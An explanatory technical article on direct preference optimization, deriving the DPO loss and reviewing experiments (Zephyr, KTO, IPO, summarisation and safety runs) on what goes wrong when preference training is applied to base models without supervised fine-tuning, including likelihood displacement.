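# How preference optimization fails without supervised fine-tuning

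## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one answer to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. Because example answers are expensive to write and every stage takes computing time, developers may be tempted to shorten or skip SFT. The resulting model often rambles, repeats itself or fails to stop, because of how a language model assigns probability to an answer and what the DPO loss measures.

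### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, one factor per token:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model as a probability distribution over responses. Products of many numbers below one shrink quickly. If every token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability of about 7 in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −21 in this case).

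The last factor is the probability of a special token that marks the end of the response. A model that gives this token too little probability keeps writing, even if the answer was good up to that point.

### What each training stage changes

Pretraining adjusts a model on a very large body of text to make each next token more probable given the text before it. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Even a very large base model can produce the right answer and then fail to stop. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, but then continues with text about a governor, a senator, an online gambling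 law and the calendar for 2009.

SFT keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts with good answers. Developers normally leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. They also use a lower learning rate than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. An exercise that comes with Lambert's book trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of human-written examples, and prints sample answers every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. A few hundred steps later, it answers the same prompts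 concisely and ends its answers properly.

Preference training uses whole responses and the contrasts between them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes SFT as training the model on "what to do", while many preference methods add "what not to do". SFT lowers the probability of other answers only as a side effect of raising the given one, whereas a preference loss deliberately lowers the probability of a particular response. Much of the change from preference training is in tone and format, with a smaller gain in ability. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes preference training after SFT as common practice because it makes training more stable and improves results.

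### From the Bradley–Terry model to the loss

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how judges compare. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, which gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad r_i=r(x,y_i),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by one has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by three has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and DPO relies on this.

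RLHF looks for the policy with the highest reward, minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

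The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. Beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

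This problem has an exact solution. Collect both terms under one expectation, divide by $-\beta$ so that the maximum becomes a minimum, and the quantity to minimise is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Up to a constant, that is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

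A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. If one response is a million times rarer than another under the reference, it needs about $13.8\,\beta$ more reward to be equally likely under $\pi^*$, which is one reason the choice of reference matters.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

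$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\log\big[\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term, the one with $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so in the Bradley–Terry difference it cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and what is left of the reward is the implicit reward, which compares the policy's probability of a response with the reference policy's:

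$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\log\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, $m_\theta$. Ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss, an average over all the preference pairs:

$$m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$ Training needs four log probabilities per pair, with no reward model and no sampling.

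### Where the loss starts and which way it pushes

At the first step, the policy is normally an exact copy of the reference. Both ratios therefore equal one, their logarithms and the margin are zero, and the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. An SFT model and a base model, each serving as its own reference, start with this same loss, so you cannot tell from the initial loss whether a model can answer a question.

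The loss on a pair falls to 0.31 when the margin reaches one. With beta at 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, this requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold relative to the reference. If the whole gain fell on a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token's probability would need to rise by only about 5%.

The gradient shows how the parameters move:

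$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front weights each pair, starting at one half and moving toward one for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and toward zero for pairs it ranks right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper swaps the two rewards in the weight; the main text is correct.) Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it can also improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls further.

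### On-policy and off-policy pairs

In the original recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy and then collect human labels. These pairs are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model being trained. Off-policy responses come from other sources, such as other models, human writers or an older dataset. As training changes the policy, earlier samples become less on-policy, so some researchers draw new ones in each round. For example, the on-policy runs in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) draw two answers from the current policy and use a ranking model, PairRM, to pick the better one. Off-policy DPO has become popular because reusing an existing dataset is much easier.

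Researchers have not settled how much the source of the responses matters. *CroCo* (2026) tested this on the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B by varying only the source. With the model's own responses, DPO won in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from another model, aya-3B, the best gain over the baseline was 1.7 points, and results in many settings were flat or slightly worse. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, bet instead that the contrast within a pair matters more than who wrote it. Lambert recounts that they took chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) emphasize the quality of the chosen responses. They also point out that DPO has no explicit signal to promote a good response that appears in none of the pairs.

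A base model mostly continues a prompt instead of answering it, so training on preferences between its own samples does little to teach it to answer. Lambert lists collecting preference data among the steps that require some basic instruction-following ability. DPO on a base model therefore nearly always uses off-policy data, and the gap between that data and the model's own output is unusually wide.

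### What SFT supplies before DPO begins

SFT teaches the model the conversation format. Chat models read a dialogue as one stream of tokens in which special markers separate the system's instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns. A base model has typically learned only the markers for the start and end of a text, plus padding. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes SFT as the stage that introduces and stabilises the conversation format, and every later stage in that project starts from the SFT checkpoint.

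Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also teaches the model when to stop. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that, for a model that plays the user rather than the assistant, the SFT loss covers the turn-ending token as well as the words, so the model learns to end its turns. DPO doesn't consistently raise the probability of that token, because the rejected response normally ends with it too.

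SFT also raises the probability of responses that resemble the chosen ones. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that a base model often answered school mathematics problems with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to reason step by step in a set format. The preference data favored worked solutions, which were far from what the model tended to write.

Finally, SFT supplies the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference as an anchor that keeps updates within a controlled range. Its usefulness therefore depends on the quality of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, on only the chosen responses, which is itself a form of SFT. They recommend the same whenever an SFT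 model is missing. So even the original DPO experiments never applied the method to an untouched base model.

### Four meanings of "without SFT"

Writers use the phrase for at least four different practices, and the consequences differ.

Taken literally, preference optimization without supervised fine-tuning means running DPO on a base model, with that same model as the reference. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues did this with models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that the resulting models tend to ramble and invent entire conversations. Raghavendra and colleagues did the same with models below 10 billion parameters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also compares DPO alone with SFT alone and with the two in sequence, but the loss it prints omits the reference policy, so its results are less direct evidence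 about DPO as derived above.

Other work shortens the SFT stage. Raghavendra and colleagues held the total at 10,000 examples and cut the SFT share to 10%, 1% and 0%. *SKIP* (2026), a method for concise reasoning, starts from eight worked examples. The model generates more in the same style, the developers keep the correct ones, and a brief round of SFT on them teaches the model the answer format and when to stop before DPO begins. According to *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that detect software vulnerabilities, general-purpose work typically gives the model only one or two passes over the SFT data before preference training. For vulnerability detection, however, the study found that longer SFT considerably improved the later DPO results.

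A different approach merges SFT into the preference loss. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty based on the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, and needs no reference policy. *Thomson* (2026) dropped the separate SFT stage because naive SFT quickly damaged the model's general abilities, and built a supervised component into DPO training instead. Both methods still train on example answers, but without a separate stage. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that ORPO seemed to depend less on an SFT starting point than offline DPO, which needed one to work well.

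Last, a developer may skip SFT because someone else has already done it, as when applying DPO to a downloaded "instruct" model. Rafailov and colleagues also started their summarisation experiment from a publicly available SFT model. Such a model has already learned the response format and when to produce the end token, and it can serve as the reference policy, so if DPO then fails, missing SFT is not the cause.

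Most of the evidence on skipping SFT comes from experiments that run DPO directly on base models and compare the results with DPO after a full or shortened SFT stage. The models are mostly small by current standards, and the preference data is fixed in advance. This evidence applies only partly to losses that merge SFT with preference optimization, since they keep the supervised signal, and hardly at all to models that were already instruction-tuned.

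## Experiments that compare preference training with and without SFT

Researchers measure what SFT contributes by training copies of one base model with SFT alone, preference training alone, and SFT followed by preference training. DPO alone does much worse than the other two approaches in conversation, but often does better on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Results on summarisation and safety vary with the model and the loss function.

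### DPO alone on Mistral 7B

The starkest result comes from *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team set out to build a chat model without human annotation from Mistral 7B, then the strongest base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They cut it from 1.47 million dialogues to about 200,000 after an early model learned bad habits from it, such as starting its answer with "I don't have personal experiences" when a user asked how to clean a car. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four model responses scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

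They trained Mistral 7B in four ways and tested each model on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and each conversation includes a follow-up question. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 4.76 | 30.76% |
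| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Skipping SFT lowers the AlpacaEval score by far more than the uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but adding DPO to SFT raises it by less than that. DPO's benefit is clearer on MT-Bench, and it grew with more training. The released Zephyr-7B, which had three epochs (passes over the data) of DPO instead of one, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval.

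Tunstall and colleagues' conclusion that without SFT, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback" is stronger than their results support. The comparison has no score for Mistral 7B before DPO, so it doesn't show how much DPO improved the model. The model trained with DPO alone scored 4.76, which is poor but well above the 2.75 of StableLM-Tuned-α, a chat model of the same size that had been through SFT.

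Tunstall and colleagues' own sample conversation suggests a narrower problem. The user asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the second person in a race. The models with and without SFT gave the correct answer in the same two sentences, but the model without SFT then repeatedly printed the markers for system, user and assistant turns with nothing between them. Both models answered a follow-up trick question about overtaking the last person incorrectly, and again only the model without SFT printed empty markers afterward. The researchers attribute the empty markers to a failure to learn the chat template that these markers form.

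In this one example, skipping SFT harmed the model's formatting and its ability to stop, but not the content of its answer. A GPT-4 grader grades the whole output, so a correct answer followed by many empty markers gets a low grade. Cutting each answer at the first stray marker and grading it again would show how much of the drop comes from format, but Tunstall and colleagues report no such test.

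### Extra data and larger updates

Skipping SFT in the Zephyr experiment also removed most of the training. The DPO-only model was trained on just the 64,000 preference pairs, without the 200,000 SFT dialogues. It also learned in much smaller steps, because the peak learning rate in DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of the 2 × 10⁻⁵ used in SFT.

DPO made more updates than SFT, about 2,000 per epoch against roughly 390 if each SFT training sequence held one dialogue. Both stages used the AdamW optimiser, with which the learning rate roughly sets how far a parameter can move in one update. By this estimate, the learning rate times the number of updates, SFT could still move the parameters about eight times as far. DPO's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ suits small corrections to a model that can already hold a conversation, but it may be too low to teach a base model a new format in one epoch.

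In the third row of the table, a second round of SFT, this time on the best UltraFeedback responses, lowered both scores. The chosen responses therefore did not work well as extra example answers for a model already trained on UltraChat, but this doesn't settle the question of data. A cleaner control would run SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the pairs they came from, so that both models see the same text.

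Ethayarajh and colleagues came close to that design. Their SFT targets were a subset of the chosen responses in the preference data, so SFT gave the model an extra pass over some of that text but no new text. They trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The data combined three public datasets: Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAssistant, and Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the SFT target for the same prompt, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

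On the Llama models, DPO alone again did worse than SFT followed by DPO, so the 200,000 extra dialogues in Zephyr can't be the whole explanation. However, the models trained with SFT first still got an extra pass over the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that DPO always needs SFT for the best results.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that in models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added virtually nothing to SFT alone. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models matched or beat the SFT targets in the test data, and only with DPO or a related loss. The researchers expect that preference training would add more with stronger base models, or with SFT data that differed more from the preference data. Zephyr had both, and DPO improved its MT-Bench score.

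### Losses that cope better with a base model

The same experiments tested KTO, which learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. On Llama 13B and 30B, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO, which was true of no other method in the comparison. KTO alone also beat DPO alone at all three Llama sizes, and the difference was statistically significant at 7B and 30B after correction for multiple comparisons.

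The Pythia models showed no significant difference between KTO and DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of loss matters only once a model has enough capacity. Response length probably explains part of the Llama result, because DPO without SFT made responses much longer, while KTO did not, and the judge was told to value conciseness.

A later experiment in the same paper used Llama-3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the model won 11.25% of comparisons with KTO alone and 10.59% with SFT first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 65.26 with KTO alone and 65.15 with SFT first. SFT helped only on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where it raised the score from 57.92 to 60.20. These runs used the best beta for each case and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO.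 The higher rate could have helped the base model learn to chat. But it can't explain the earlier Llama results, because KTO ran at DPO's default rate there and still came out ahead.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to IPO and CPO, alongside DPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap between the two responses. CPO drops the reference policy and adds an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. They used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, as the Zephyr team had, and used the Zephyr project's SFT model for the runs that included SFT. Every run lasted one epoch, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

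Without SFT, the DPO and IPO models scored below the model trained only with SFT on MT-Bench, while the KTO and CPO models scored about the same as it. CPO's supervised term explains its result, because it trains the model on example answers throughout. KTO has no such term, so its success shows that a preference loss can teach a base model to converse without a supervised term.

Saeidi and colleagues then started from an instruction-tuned model, Mistral-Instruct 7B. IPO scored highest on MT-Bench with 7.60, followed by DPO and KTO at 7.51, further SFT at 7.47, and CPO at 7.08. IPO had done badly on the base model with the same pairs, so its poor result there came from the starting model. CPO's built-in supervised term, which helped on a base model, gave no advantage on a model that could already chat.

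### Higher scores without SFT on knowledge and mathematics

The results for the same models are nearly reversed on academic benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last column shows the average score on seven tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Reasoning |
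|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.92 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 66.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.88 | 30.62 | 44.78 | 68.3 |
| DPO | 63.14 | 36.01 | 51.20 | 70.6 |
| SFT, then IPO | 59.87 | 31.31 | 41.37 | 67.2 |
| IPO | 62.44 | 19.86 | 52.28 | 70.7 |
| SFT, then CPO | 59.14 | 27.89 | 45.10 | 67.1 |
| CPO | 62.61 | 34.19 | 50.04 | 69.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 59.53 | 34.72 | 45.90 | 68.8 |
| KTO | 62.31 | 42.15 | 52.98 | 71.1 |

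(For SFT followed by DPO, Saeidi and colleagues print a reasoning average of 65.64, which is their average for question answering. The seven reasoning scores average 68.3.)

In the table, models trained with every loss did better without SFT on MMLU, TruthfulQA and reasoning, with one exception: IPO scored more than 11 points lower on GSM8K without SFT.

A model can do well on these tests but badly in conversation because the tests require little writing. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the test software compares the model's probabilities for the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to use a chat template or end its response at the right point. GSM8K does require a written solution, but the prompt includes five solved problems that show the format, and base models are good at continuing a pattern.

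Direct preference training probably did better on MMLU because it avoided damage that SFT caused. SFT alone scored 60.92, and every preference method that followed it scored lower, while all four direct runs scored above 62. But the tables don't include Mistral 7B before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether DPO raised its score or left it unchanged.

The run with SFT followed by DPO also looks weak. Zephyr-7B was trained with the same kind of SFT and the same preference data, but with three epochs of DPO, and Tunstall and colleagues report that it scores 61.44 on MMLU and 57.44 on TruthfulQA. DPO alone beats Zephyr-7B by 1.7 points on MMLU, compared with 3.3 against the weaker run, but trails it by 6 points on TruthfulQA. Small differences in test set-up may account for some of this. Even so, skipping SFT appears to improve truthfulness only when the comparison is with SFT followed by a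 short DPO run.

### Summarisation with newer base models

All the chat comparisons used base models from 2024 or earlier. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used two newer ones, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to test whether preferences that a model learns on one kind of text carry over to another. Some of their runs skip SFT and use the base model as the reference policy, a setup they call direct alignment.

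In the summarisation task, the models learned from 92,000 preference pairs about Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with one by a human. The SFT stage in the standard run used Reddit summaries too, so neither stage showed the model any news. These are the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on the news articles:

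| | No preference training | DPO on Reddit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 15.96% | 38.29% |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 36.07% | 58.09% |

SFT added about 20 points whether or not DPO followed, and DPO added about 22 with or without SFT first. SFT followed by DPO was clearly best. DPO alone did slightly better than SFT alone, whereas in the Zephyr comparison it did much worse.

The task may explain the difference, since a summary is a single short text and needs no second speaker. The learning rate may also matter. Karouzos and colleagues report a DPO learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in their main text and 10⁻⁵ in their appendix, both higher than Zephyr's 5 × 10⁻⁷. But they trained only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), which usually takes a higher rate, so their rates are hard to compare exactly with Zephyr's.

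Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT helped Llama much more with DPO when the SFT example answers resembled the responses in the preference pairs. After SFT on news summaries, DPO on Reddit pairs raised the model's win rate only from 66.20% to 67.83% on Reddit posts and from 54.90% to 56.82% on news. When they added a round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO, the final win rates were 91.88% on Reddit posts and 65.56% on news.

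OLMo-3-7B, by contrast, reached 91.00% on Reddit posts after SFT on news summaries and then DPO on the Reddit pairs, with no second round of SFT. The two stages therefore do not always need to match, even among models of similar size on the same task.

DPO can also fail to improve a model when the example answers used for SFT are already good enough. Karouzos and colleagues had a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write news summaries. SFT on these summaries brought Llama-3.1-8B to 83.37% on news, but DPO on pairs that favored the same summaries over human ones then lowered this to 78.50%. The judge preferred the large model's summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of the news pairs the team checked, so a model could score very well just by imitating the large model's.

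### Question answering and the limit on length

In the question-answering task, the models learned from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and then answered questions from AskCulinary. SFT made little difference here. Llama-3.1-8B won 61.37% of comparisons with the human answers about cooking before this training, 60.08% after SFT on AskEngineers, and 61.45% after SFT followed by DPO.

A base model beats human answers surprisingly often, and the evaluation settings may have helped it. Karouzos and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 1,024 tokens but cut off answers at 128 tokens in the question-answering and safety tasks. In those two tasks, the judge would see only the opening of an answer that would otherwise have rambled on for pages, so we can learn little from them about whether a model without SFT stops when its answer is complete.

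The judge, GPT-5-nano, is also imprecise. Five volunteers compared pairs of answers, and their agreement with it ranged from 62% to 80%, about the same as their agreement with each other. The judge is accurate enough to detect the 20-point differences in summarisation, but not the differences of one or two points between the training methods here.

### Safety with and without SFT

To test safety, Karouzos and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two responses to a harmful request. They trained the models on requests about cybercrime, then also tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. OpenAI's moderation model scored the responses as a percentage, with higher scores meaning safer behavior.

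Untrained OLMo-3-7B scored 35.94% on cybercrime and 48.22% on violence and physical harm. DPO without SFT raised these scores to 55.20% and 58.12%. KTO without SFT raised them to 74.52% and 76.49%, and the latter was the best result of any OLMo run on the dataset's own labels, including runs that began with SFT. On this measure, a base model can learn from preferences directly, and the choice of loss mattered more than whether SFT came first.

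The worst drop in the safety experiments was in a model that had SFT. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo on safe and helpful replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote to the harmful requests. After SFT alone, OLMo scored 99.78% on cybercrime and 95.64% on violence and physical harm. DPO then lowered these scores to 74.52% and 63.14%, even though the preference pairs favored the same safe replies.

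KTO and ORPO kept OLMo above 95% after the same SFT, so a shortage of SFT can't be responsible. Llama-3.1-8B also stayed above 95% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in some models, but not others, DPO's contrast between two responses can overwrite what SFT taught about safety.

### Which deficits recur

Three teams found that models are weak at open-ended conversation after DPO on a base model. Their results are not entirely independent, because Saeidi and colleagues reused Zephyr's base model, preference data and SFT model. The Llama experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues are more valuable confirmation because they used other models and data.

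SFT makes a model less likely to invent the other side of a conversation but doesn't rule it out, and how far it prevents the problem is less certain. Ethayarajh and colleagues print a conversation in which a user asks Llama-30B, trained with SFT and then DPO, for shows like *Breaking Bad*. The model answered, then wrote several more turns for both the user and itself. The output was so long that the team had to shorten it for print.

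Losses of knowledge do not recur across these experiments. If anything, DPO alone preserved more knowledge than SFT, at least on tests that supply the answer format. Summarisation falls in between. Skipping SFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on news articles by about 20 points, but DPO alone still improved it considerably.

The chat results don't show how much of DPO's deficit without SFT comes from its loss and how much comes from settings chosen for models that have already been through SFT. All three teams ran DPO at one such setting, its customary learning rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. KTO and CPO worked adequately on a base model at the same rate, so the low rate can't be the only obstacle. Running DPO on a current base model at several higher rates, and for more than one epoch, would separate the two causes.

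## Why the loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely

Some of DPO's trouble with base models comes from the loss itself and would remain at any learning rate. The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen with or without SFT, but the chosen response starts at a very different likelihood in the two cases.

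### One equation for two probabilities

Rearranging the margin shows what training can change:

$$m_\theta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference policy is frozen, so the second logarithm is a fixed number for each pair. During training, the loss therefore changes only with the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one.

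In this example, the reference policy gives a prompt's chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected response 0.20 and all other responses together 0.50, and beta is 0.1. The table shows two ways to reach the same loss from these probabilities, followed by a model that starts with much lower ones.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
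| After training, chosen response falls | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.505 |
| After training, chosen response rises | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.505 |
| Low start | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.693 |
| Low start, after training | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99899 | 0.505 |

In the second row, the chosen response has fallen to a third of its initial probability and the rejected one to a two-hundredth. The margin is 0.1 × (ln 1/3 − ln 1/200), or 0.42, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.42), or about 0.505. Nine times out of ten, the model now produces neither response. The third row has the same loss with the chosen response at a probability of 0.90, because the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one in both rows.

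The last two rows resemble a base model. Both probabilities start a hundred times lower than in the first model but shrink by the same factors, so the DPO losses are the same. The SFT loss would start at 1.20 for the first model and 5.81 for the second, and it would fall only if the chosen response became more likely. DPO could also raise the second model's probability of the chosen response to 0.90, but it does not penalize the model for leaving that probability near 0.001.

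The chosen response can become less likely without harm if the probability it loses moves to other answers that are just as good. But the loss on the pair doesn't depend on which other responses gain that probability.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as having two unknown probabilities and only one constraint. In its example, beta is 1, the two responses start at probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which would make the ratio 5. The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, but both can keep falling toward zero while their ratio stays at 20.

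A policy with a lower DPO loss can even have both a lower win rate over the original model and a greater distance from it, the two things DPO is meant to balance. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares two policies that choose among three responses. The one with the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate over the original model (0.69 against 0.70) and has moved further from it.

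### What finite preference data leave open

With ordinary preference data, even reaching the lowest loss doesn't guarantee a model that gives good answers. This makes displacement more serious, because further training may not correct it.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 80% of judges prefer one response to another, the best-fitting margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. With beta at 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the other must be about a million times what they are under the reference model, which is extreme but finite. If all judges agree, the best-fitting margin is infinite, and the probability of the rejected response must go to zero whatever the value of beta. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

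Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in response to this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they noted that the separate reward model in RLHF is an important source of regularization, which discourages fitting the data too closely, and that DPO removes it. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) state in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that, as beta varies, DPO's best policy moves between the reference policy and the single best response, provided that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a condition that data with one label per pair do not meet.

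IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the rejected response's probability no longer has to approach zero. But if the target were a ratio of 100 to 1, probabilities of 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.001 for the rejected one would meet it just as well as 0.90 and 0.009. This fits the earlier result that IPO, like DPO, did badly in conversation when training started from a base model.

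In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which solutions minimize DPO's loss when no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. They assumed that training can set the probability of each response freely. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can end up on responses that never appear in the data. They point out that beta can slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't change which solutions minimize the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows the same thing in a plot of the loss, which is lowest where the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability.

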